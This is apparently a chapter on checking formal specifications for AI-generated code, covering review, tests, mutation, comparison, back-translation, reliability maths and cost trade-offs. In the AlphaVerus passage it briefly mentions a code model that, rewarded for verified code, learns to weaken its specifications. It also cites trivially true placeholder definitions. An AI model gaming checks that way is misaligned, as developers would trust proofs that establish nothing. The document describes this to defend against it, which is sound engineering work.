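The obvious safeguard is to have a person read the specification, and *Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable. Its examples include a Lean file that compiled even though it defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as `True`. After the developers banned such placeholders, the next file defined the term correctly but left out the theorem. No check of form can establish that two statements mean the same thing, so the argument for human review is sound, though people may not do it well.

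*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports a test of 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods. The participants read rules for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid, written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. They had to decide whether the rules would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They also tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate on valid rules than on invalid ones. A reviewer with this bias can let bad specifications through.

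The task was harder than checking most postconditions, because the participants had to work out everything the rules would permit over the course of a game. Someone reading the common-elements contract only has to notice that a condition is missing, but the researchers who built the dataset overlooked this and labelled the contract "strong".

Asking readers to rate a specification is an even weaker check. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the notation rated SpecSyn's model-written specifications of 14 functions about as highly as the reference versions, with no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the specifications were readable, but it doesn't show whether the students would have caught a mistake, because a clear specification can still omit something.

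Expert review can find errors that proofs miss. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers reviewed 300 Lean problems against their English descriptions, without help from a model. The review and later proofs confirmed errors in 22 of them. The study also compares review with attempts to prove that each postcondition agreed with a second, executable version. Of 14 specification errors, review alone found nine, proof attempts alone found two, and both found three. In the nine that only the reviewer caught, the two versions provably agreed, but both stated the wrong condition.

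Reviewers also disagree. Three people gave the translation about matrices that Zhang and colleagues describe scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In another case, a majority accepted a translation that had dropped the hypothesis a ≤ b, and Lean confirmed that the statement was false without it. Reviewers are better at judging whether a statement concerns the right subject than at finding the one case where it fails, and a computer can help find that case.

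### Running examples against the specification

A developer can also check a specification against the tests that a user approved before any code existed. Suppose TiCoder proposes [1,2,3,4] as the output for [1,2,3,2,4], and the user rejects it and types [1,3,4]. The specification must accept the typed answer, which belongs in T, and reject the proposed one, which belongs in M. GPT-4's specification for "remove duplicates" fails on both. The check takes seconds, and a developer can run it before anyone spends hours on a proof. A team that moves from tests to a complete specification should therefore keep the tests.

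Some specifications contain conditions that an ordinary program can't evaluate. Lahiri uses a verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts a particular output. If the verifier can't prove this for a wrong output, he counts the output as rejected, although the verifier may only have run out of time. Agarwal and colleagues instead extended a feature of Verus that compiles specifications into Rust code, so that they could run the specifications.

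The tests came from the contest site and from "hacks", inputs that contestants had written to break each other's programs. Examples of correct behaviour were not enough to judge a specification. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 58%, but it would have scored 77% if judged only on what a specification must accept. Developers tend to write down right answers, so they may have to deliberately add examples of wrong ones.

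Wang and colleagues measured how much such tests miss. The tests rejected 23.6% of the contracts that Verus had accepted. Of the contracts that passed every test, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The rest could still be correct, because a failed proof doesn't establish a difference. To avoid this uncertainty, the researchers altered 943 contracts in known directions and counted how many of the changes the tests detected.

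| Change to the contract | Detected |
|---|---|
| Precondition excludes valid inputs | 391 of 394 |
| Precondition admits extra inputs | 46 of 62 |
| Postcondition allows more results | 334 of 415 |
| Postcondition allows fewer results | 0 of 72 |

The zero follows from how the researchers made the tests. They got the correct outputs by running a reference program, and they kept an altered contract only if its own program still satisfied it. As long as the two programs return the same results, no recorded output can violate the stricter postcondition. A team that creates tests by recording what its program does will have the same problem. If the shop's program always lists Ann before Bob, every recorded test fits a contract that requires Ann first. To expose the extra requirement, the owner has to say that Bob could come first too, and the test suite has to store both orders as correct.

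Some other changes went undetected because the invalid test inputs broke several requirements at once. One contract required N to be greater than 0 and a list to have length N. When the researchers deleted the first requirement, no test detected the change, because every invalid input in the suite also broke another requirement, such as the one about length. A good wrong example breaks one condition and satisfies the rest. In the common-elements table, [2,2,3] does this because it contains exactly the shared numbers but repeats one.

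### Looking for a bad program that passes

Another method is to alter the program and keep the specification. If a developer replaces the body of the common-elements function with `return []`, the function still passes verification against the one-way contract. This shows that the contract is too weak for every pair of lists that share an element, whereas altering an output shows this for only one pair.

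A model can search for such programs. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaVerus, a system that writes verified Rust, tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program. Its developers added this step because a model rewarded for verified code would otherwise learn to weaken its specifications. The searching agent should be rewarded for finding a bad program, so that it has no reason to protect the specification.

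If the verifier accepts an altered program that the user would reject, the specification is too weak. Someone must check that the user would in fact reject it. For example, a version that returns the shared elements in reverse order would pass the two-way contract, but the user might be happy with it. Rejecting every altered program doesn't show that the specification is strong, because the alterations may have broken proofs that somebody could repair.

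Searching for bad programs can't reveal that a specification requires the wrong thing. A contract that requires one copy of each number would reject every program that returned anything else, even if the user wanted every number that appears more than once removed entirely.

### Comparing independent specifications

Comparing two specifications of the same request can reveal mistakes in either one. For Dafny contracts, as for the message formats in 3D, a solver can look for an input and output that one version accepts and the other rejects. For the two versions of the common-elements contract, it might return the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] with the output []. The user can tell that this output is wrong without reading either contract.

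The method works best if the versions come from different people or models, each working only from the request. Like comparing candidate programs, it can't expose a misreading that all the versions share. This happened with the nine errors in *AuXSpec* that only review caught, where two versions matched but were both wrong.

When two versions of a specification differ, the difference doesn't show which one is wrong, even if people wrote one of them. Half of the human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark had errors. Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious reference contracts from their 762 tasks, and reviewers judged 36 of them probably defective. One reference lacked a guarantee, and 11 generated contracts had failed comparison with it. After the researchers restored the guarantee, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to the reference.

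A comparison can also fail because the verifier can't prove that two equivalent specifications match. More than half of the contracts that at least one of Wang and colleagues' checks marked as suspect were marked only because Verus couldn't prove that a condition in one contract implied the matching condition in the other. A concrete disagreement, such as an empty list where there should be two numbers, is more useful to a user than a message that two specifications "may differ".

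### Restating the specification in plain English

Most users can't read Dafny, but a model can translate a contract back into English for them. Amster and colleagues found that the text already in the model's context can affect the translation. If that text includes the request "remove the front element", the model may say the contract does that, whether or not it does. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore has one model describe the contract without access to the request and a second model compare that description with the request.

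In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array, and the contract required the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`. That slice has the right length, but it drops the last element instead of the first. The first model described the result as all the elements except the last, and the second model reported that this didn't match the request.

The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. Some of the statements were unfaithful, and others had a different form but the same meaning. The score is the average of the share of faithful statements that the tool accepted and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejected. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single call that showed the same model both texts scored 79.6% to 84.0%, or 83.0% to 88.9% when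 the call included a list of harmless rewrites and common mistakes. Letting the describing model see the request lowered claimcheck's score by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

The advantage nearly disappeared with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well in a single call with the list as in a version of claimcheck where the judge could also read the formal statement. All the texts were short, and the researchers had created most of the errors by mechanically altering correct statements. Such errors may be easier for a model to catch than a condition that another model left out.

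Even a good judge produces many false alarms if most specifications are right. Let e be the share of specifications that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge misses, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. Zhang and colleagues give the share of its rejections that are real errors as

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

On Dafny contracts, claimcheck missed 5.5% of the incorrect contracts and rejected 8.3% of the correct ones. At those rates, 56% of its rejections are real errors if one specification in ten is wrong, but only about 10% are if one in a hundred is wrong. As models write better specifications, a developer who uses the same judge will therefore spend a larger share of review time on correct specifications, and may start to ignore the alarms. Each alarm should come with an example that the developer can check quickly.

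The restatement also has to be exact. An accurate description of the one-way contract would be "the result contains no repeats, and everything in it is in both lists", but a hurried reader could take this to mean that the result contains everything the lists share. An example such as "for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], an empty list would be acceptable" shows that the contract doesn't require this.

If the request is ambiguous, comparing it with a restatement or with code can't settle what the user meant. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives its judge a third verdict, "not decidable", for statements that are faithful under one reasonable reading and unfaithful under another. That verdict is right for "remove duplicates", so the tool should ask the user whether [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4].

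## Matching the specification to the cost of failure

Asking the user more questions and reading a contract both take time. That may be more time than preventing the mistakes is worth for a program that tidies a mailing list, but probably not for one that pays refunds. To tell the two cases apart, a team has to estimate how often the program will fail in use and how much harm each failure will do.

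### Correctness and reliability

A program is *correct* if it meets its specification on every permitted input. Engineers express its *reliability* as a failure rate per use or per hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains how the two are related. Software doesn't wear out, so any fault is there from the start, and the program is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs vary unpredictably, so its failures seem to occur at random.

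The faulty version of `largest`, which starts from 0, goes wrong only if every number in the list is negative. A shop could use it for years to find each day's biggest sale and never get a wrong answer. A weather station in Siberia that used it to find each day's highest temperature would get a wrong answer on most winter days. The program is equally incorrect in both places, but its failure rate is close to 0 at the shop and close to 1 at the weather station in winter.

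A program can also meet its specification and still be unreliable. `keep_one` does this when the specification asks for one copy of each number but the user wanted repeated numbers removed entirely. Butler and Finelli count a result as a failure only if it violates the specification. Counting every result the user would reject is more useful for deciding how much to specify.

### What failure-free tests establish

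Suppose each use of a program fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n uses all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long run of successes would be surprising, so such a run puts an upper limit on p. To find the limit at 95% confidence, set the probability of the run to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the function's failure rate, p, is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds only if the test inputs occur as often as they would in real use, something detects every wrong answer, and the function stays the same throughout. Property-based testing tools such as Hypothesis break the first condition because they favour inputs that are likely to cause failures. This makes them good for finding faults but poor for estimating a failure rate. Rules help with the second condition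 because a computer can use them to check millions of answers, too many for a person to check. The third condition means that the count of tests must restart from zero whenever an agent rewrites the function.

Testing a small function this way can be quick. A shop with records of three million past lists could run them all through `remove_duplicates` in minutes. If the shop's rules captured what the owner wanted and every output satisfied them, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about one in a million.

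The same method would take far too long for an aircraft. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. For a slightly different target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, Butler and Finelli calculate that a single copy of the system would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

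Faster tests help with programs that people use rarely. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only about 1.3 years. Faster tests don't help much with flight computers, which already handle ten or more inputs a second in normal operation.

Butler and Finelli also consider extrapolating from how a program improves as developers fix it. In one experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would meet the aircraft target. But the later bugs would show up so rarely that finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

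### Why attackers change the calculation

Test inputs can't represent real use if someone is trying to make the program fail. The C code that uses the first byte of a till's note without checking it could handle three million notes from ordinary tills without a failure, which would suggest a failure rate below one in a million. But an attacker can make it fail with one short note that starts with 200, and can send that note again every day.

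A Brookings article on formal methods makes the same point about testing in general, that attackers look for any flaw the designers overlooked. It describes an experiment from the mid-2010s in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited expert hackers to break into a helicopter's flight-control software, which developers had built with formal methods. The hackers failed. This doesn't prove the software was secure, since a better team might have succeeded, but the article notes that experienced hackers with direct access to software almost always get in.

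When code receives data from strangers, it matters whether any harmful input exists, even one that would be rare in ordinary use. A proof of correctness can establish this, but a failure rate can't.

### Failures in verified systems

A proof doesn't reduce the failure rate to zero, because its assumptions may be false. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

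| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion checked the wrong variable, so it was always true |

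Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the procedures the servers use to coordinate, in more than eight months of looking. They also sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 were protocol bugs. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a verified component can violate a supposedly proved property only if the code has a bug and the specification or verifier has a gap in the same place.

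The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) asked instead which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. That is the right comparison for a team with a budget, but the researchers didn't make it.

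Of the bugs in the 555 reports, 390 were in storage code and management tools, and proving the protocols correct would have prevented about 2%. These counts can help decide where to spend a budget, but they aren't enough to decide what to prove, because the 2% may include some of the most damaging bugs.

### A rule for choosing

Lahiri advises teams to invest further in specifications as their reliability needs demand, but he doesn't explain how to work out when to stop. A simple rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected total cost:

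total cost = C + N × p × L

C is the cost of writing, reviewing and checking the specification, N is the number of uses, p is the probability that a use fails, and L is the average loss from a failure. Suppose a program will run 10,000 times and the team has these options, all with invented numbers:

| Option | Cost of specification and review (C) | Failure probability (p) | Expected failures in 10,000 uses |
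|---|---|---|---|
| A few tests | $200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| General rules | $2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Complete specification and proof | $50,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |

The best option depends on the loss:

| Loss per failure (L) | Total with tests | Total with rules | Total with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $210 | $2,001 | $50,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,200 | $3,000 | $50,010 |
| $10 million | $10,000,200 | $1,002,000 | $60,000 |

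Tests are cheapest in the first row, rules in the second and proof in the third. Tests and rules cost the same when a failure costs $2,000, and rules and proof cost the same when it costs about $485,000.

A proof can be worthwhile even when each failure costs little, if the code runs often enough. Suppose a decompression library runs a billion times and each failure costs someone $10. The total cost is about $1 million with tests, $102,000 with rules and $51,000 with proof. This is another reason it made sense for Anthropic to start with open-source libraries.

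Suppose AI cuts the combined cost of specifying, reviewing and proving from $50,000 to $1,000. At a loss of $10,000 per failure, the total for proof is then $1,010, compared with $3,000 for rules. But if a person must spend $5,000 worth of time confirming that the complete specification is right, the total for proof is at least $5,010, even if the proof itself is free. Rules would still cost less, because their $3,000 total already includes the time to review them.

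### When the probabilities are guesses

A team rarely knows how likely its code is to fail. To support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 by testing, it would need 30,000 failure-free tests that matched real use. For 1 in 10 million, it would need 30 million. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

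The decision rule can still help, because the same choice may be best across a wide range of guesses. At $10,000 per failure, writing rules is better than writing tests if the rules bring the failure probability below 8.2 in 100,000, which means preventing only about a fifth of the failures that the tests would let through. A team that can't say whether rules would prevent half of those failures or nine-tenths should still write them.

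The figure for proof is the most sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the complete specification has an error that affects one use in 1,000. Specification errors are common enough to make that plausible. The possibility of such an error adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the failure probability, which is a hundred times the figure in the table. At $10 million per failure, the total with proof rises from $60,000 to about $1.06 million, slightly more than the total with rules. Halving the chance of that error would save about $500,000, so the team should spend any additional money on checking the specification first.

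### Failures that happen together

The rule adds up average losses, and an average doesn't show whether failures come singly or all at once. This matters when the loss from each failure depends on how many others occur with it. Suppose a shop's program pays wrong refunds only on 29 February. Its failure rate over four years looks low, but a thousand wrong refunds on one day could empty the shop's bank account, whereas the shop could have corrected the same number spread over four years.

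Failures that happen together also undermine backups. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on a given input is about 3 in a trillion. At one input per second, the system would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing each hour. If the failures aren't independent, that chance could be as high as about 1 in 100.

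In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This dependence is much harder to detect in highly reliable software. If joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a team could test for 100 years and probably see none.

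A team that uses tests, an AI reviewer and runtime checks can't multiply their miss rates to get the chance that a fault escapes all three, because a single misreading of the specification can get past several of them.

### Harm that nobody can undo, or that falls on others

The rule treats one chance in 1,000 of losing $10 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000. A large insurer might agree, but a shop worth $1 million would not survive losing $10 million. Many people reject the comparison altogether for deaths and other harm that money can't repair. A team can instead set the highest failure probability it will accept and choose the cheapest specification that stays within that limit. The team still has to show that the specification does stay within it, which testing often can't do.

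The result also depends on whose losses the team counts. Kleppmann suggests that developers use so little formal verification partly because users, not developers, pay for bugs. Suppose a failure costs $10 million, of which the developer pays $10,000 and its customers pay the rest. The developer's expected cost is lowest with rules, at $3,000. When everyone's losses are counted, the expected cost is about $1 million with rules and $60,000 with proof. Liability law, contracts and regulation can make the developer count more of the loss.

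### What safety standards require

Safety standards mostly don't require developers to estimate p for software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in airliners, the developer first determines how bad a failure could be. Software is Level A if its failure could cause a crash, and Level E if its failure has no effect on safety, as with a film player for passengers. The developer must meet 71 objectives for Level A, 26 for Level D and none for Level E.

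The levels also determine how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if reverse thrust should engage only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has requested it, one test must make both conditions true, and two more must each make a different one false. These tests reveal that the code omits a condition only if a requirement mentions that condition.

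A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some of this testing with proofs. They must justify the method and the assumptions behind each proof, and must still run some tests on the real hardware. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, most of them in code that connected a verified program to its surroundings, are a good reason for both conditions.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that operates continuously, the highest level allows between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours. This target applies to the whole safety function, including its hardware. For the software, the standard recommends techniques for each level, and it recommends formal methods most strongly at the highest level.

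Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in some cases but unlikely to be practical in all, so standards are unlikely to require it. A team that could measure reliability but only follows the standard may therefore miss a worthwhile way to reduce risk. However, the standards also give guidance to teams that can't measure reliability at all.

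### How Amazon checks its storage service

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Amazon's S3, which stores customers' files, checked ShardStore, the software that manages the disks on a storage server. ShardStore had over 40,000 lines of Rust, its code changed often, and its specification was not fixed, so the team judged full verification impractical.

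Instead, the engineers wrote a small *reference model* of each component, a simple program that gives the right answers but isn't built to be fast or survive a crash. For example, one component keeps its index in a complicated structure on disk, and its reference model is an ordinary lookup table. A test applies the same random sequence of operations to both and compares the results. They extended some models to describe what a crash may lose, and used a different tool to explore the orders in which simultaneous operations could run.

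The models came to 450 lines, about 1% as long as the implementation. The models and the code that runs the checks together were 20% as long. By contrast, the verified storage systems that Bornholt and colleagues cite needed three to ten times as much proof as code. Two experts worked on the checks for nine months and a third for three months, and then ordinary engineers took over most of the work.

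The checks stopped 16 problems from reaching customers, including two mistakes in the reference models. They also missed a bug at first. An engineer had added a cache, which keeps copies of data in memory, and every test made it so large that the code for handling data missing from the cache never ran. A colleague found the bug by reading that code, and the tests found it too after the team made the cache smaller.

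Amazon had also reduced L. S3 keeps copies of each file on several servers, so if one server loses its data in a crash, the customer loses nothing and Amazon only has to copy the data again. Copies protect less against a fault that every server shares, but Amazon introduced ShardStore gradually, alongside older software that could do the same job, which would limit the damage from such a fault.

Amazon uses stronger checks elsewhere. According to *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, engineers modelled S3's protocol in P, a language for modelling communicating systems, before changing the protocol to guarantee that customers always read the latest version of a file. Another tool compares logs from running systems with P models. Amazon uses proofs mainly for security boundaries, such as the part of its Firecracker software that separates a customer's virtual machine from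 the computer it runs on.

Proof can also help engineers make code faster. Amazon's engineers made RSA encryption up to 94% faster on one of the company's processors, and proved that the faster code was still correct. Without the proof, they might have considered the changes too risky. Amazon's mixture of methods fits the rule, but the article gives no failure rates or costs for the different methods, so it doesn't show that the mixture is the best one.

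### Mixing levels in one system

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends formal methods for the most critical components instead of the whole system. A shop could divide its software like this:

| Part | Likely result of a failure | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | an ugly page until someone fixes it | a look at the page and a few tests |
| Mailing list | a customer gets two letters, or none | tests that the owner has approved |
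| Refund policy | a wrong payment | rules, also checked as the program runs |
| Permission to issue refunds | theft | access rules in Cedar |
| Notes from the tills | an attacker reads the server's memory | a message format in 3D |

Matching each part's specification to the damage its failure could do works only if a fault in one part can't spread to another. If the mailing-list code can write to the payment records, a bug in it can do as much damage as a bug in the payment code, so it needs the same level of checking. The team can either specify the mailing-list code more precisely or remove its access to the payment records.

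A team can often put the most important rule in a small function and send every risky action through it:

```
def pay_refund(order, amount):
    if not 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded:
        raise ValueError("refund exceeds payment")
    order.refunded += amount
    bank.send(order.customer, amount)
```

An agent can now rewrite the refund policy every week, and the shop will still never refund more than the customer paid, as long as two assumptions hold. The first is that no other code can send money, so only this function should have access to the bank password. The second is that two servers never run the check at the same moment, since both could then approve the same refund. A proof of these few lines might cover neither assumption, so the team should test both. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for assumptions like these in the systems they studied, and the tests detected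 13 of the 16 bugs.

### When less precision is better

If the requirements keep changing, the team pays for a new specification each time. Suppose the shop changes its refund policy often enough to need ten specifications over the 10,000 uses. At $10,000 per failure, the total is $12,000 with tests (10 × $200 + $10,000) and $21,000 with rules (10 × $2,000 + $1,000). Tests are now cheaper, although rules were cheaper when the policy stayed the same.

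Some rules stay the same whenever the policy changes, such as the one that limits a refund to what the customer paid. A team can specify those rules first and rely on tests for the rest until the policy stops changing. Bornholt and colleagues similarly avoided much rewriting by modelling components whose interfaces had become stable.

Tests also make more sense when a failure is easy to reverse, because the loss is smaller. If the shop holds each refund for a day and can cancel a wrong one, a failure might cost $100 instead of $10,000. The total is then $300 with tests and $2,010 with rules. But this works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Staff would probably notice a refund of $50,000 for a $50 order, but they may never notice that the mailing list has dropped every returning customer, even though adding them back would take a minute.

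### Will cheap proofs make full verification routine?

People disagreed about how widely to use proofs before AI coding agents existed. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, reported considerable disagreement about whether proof was practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. That argument continues, though cheap AI-written proofs have changed it.

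Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that formal verification would go mainstream. He argued that bugs in most systems had cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, but that AI would make proofs much cheaper. AI would also make proofs more necessary, because people would otherwise have to review the generated code. He expected developers to eventually ignore this code, as they now ignore compiled machine code. He accepted that writing specifications would become the hard part, but thought it far easier than writing proofs. He called the danger of a model mistranslating a specification a "manageable risk".

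Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, also wants to combine AI with specification and proof, arguing that programs are useful only if they are correct or very close to it. That is too strict for a mailing-list tool, which can be useful even if it makes a mistake every week. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about 96 hours, while a comparable proof had taken months by hand. Claude could adapt the earlier proof's technique, so a proof about a new kind of program might take longer.

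Lahiri makes no such forecast. He treats proof as one level among several, for teams that need it, and considers validating specifications the main bottleneck. Spiwack is more sceptical, partly because writing specifications takes expertise beyond what programming requires. But he also expects verification to become reasonable where it used to be unthinkable, as proofs take less work to produce.

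Kleppmann appears to have been right about the cost of proofs, at least for short programs that already have specifications. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the cost of human review. In the invented example, suppose proofs become free but a person must still spend $5,000 worth of time on the complete specification. Proof is then a better choice than rules when a failure costs more than about $30,000, down from $485,000. That would make much more software worth proving, though not the mailing list.

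Kleppmann could reply that reviewing a specification replaces reading the code. A team that would otherwise spend $6,000 on reading the code saves $1,000 by spending $5,000 on the specification instead. But many teams have already stopped reading much of their agents' code, and for them the review is an added expense. They should pay for it where a failure would be costly enough, though they may not do so if their customers would bear the losses.

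Review takes much less work when many programs share the same specification. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* gives the example of Rust. Its compiler guarantees that ordinary programs have no memory errors, and programmers don't have to specify that property themselves. Such checks, like Anthropic's crash-freedom proofs, could well become routine. But a shop's owner would still have to review the specification of its refund policy, and none of these authors measures how long that would take.
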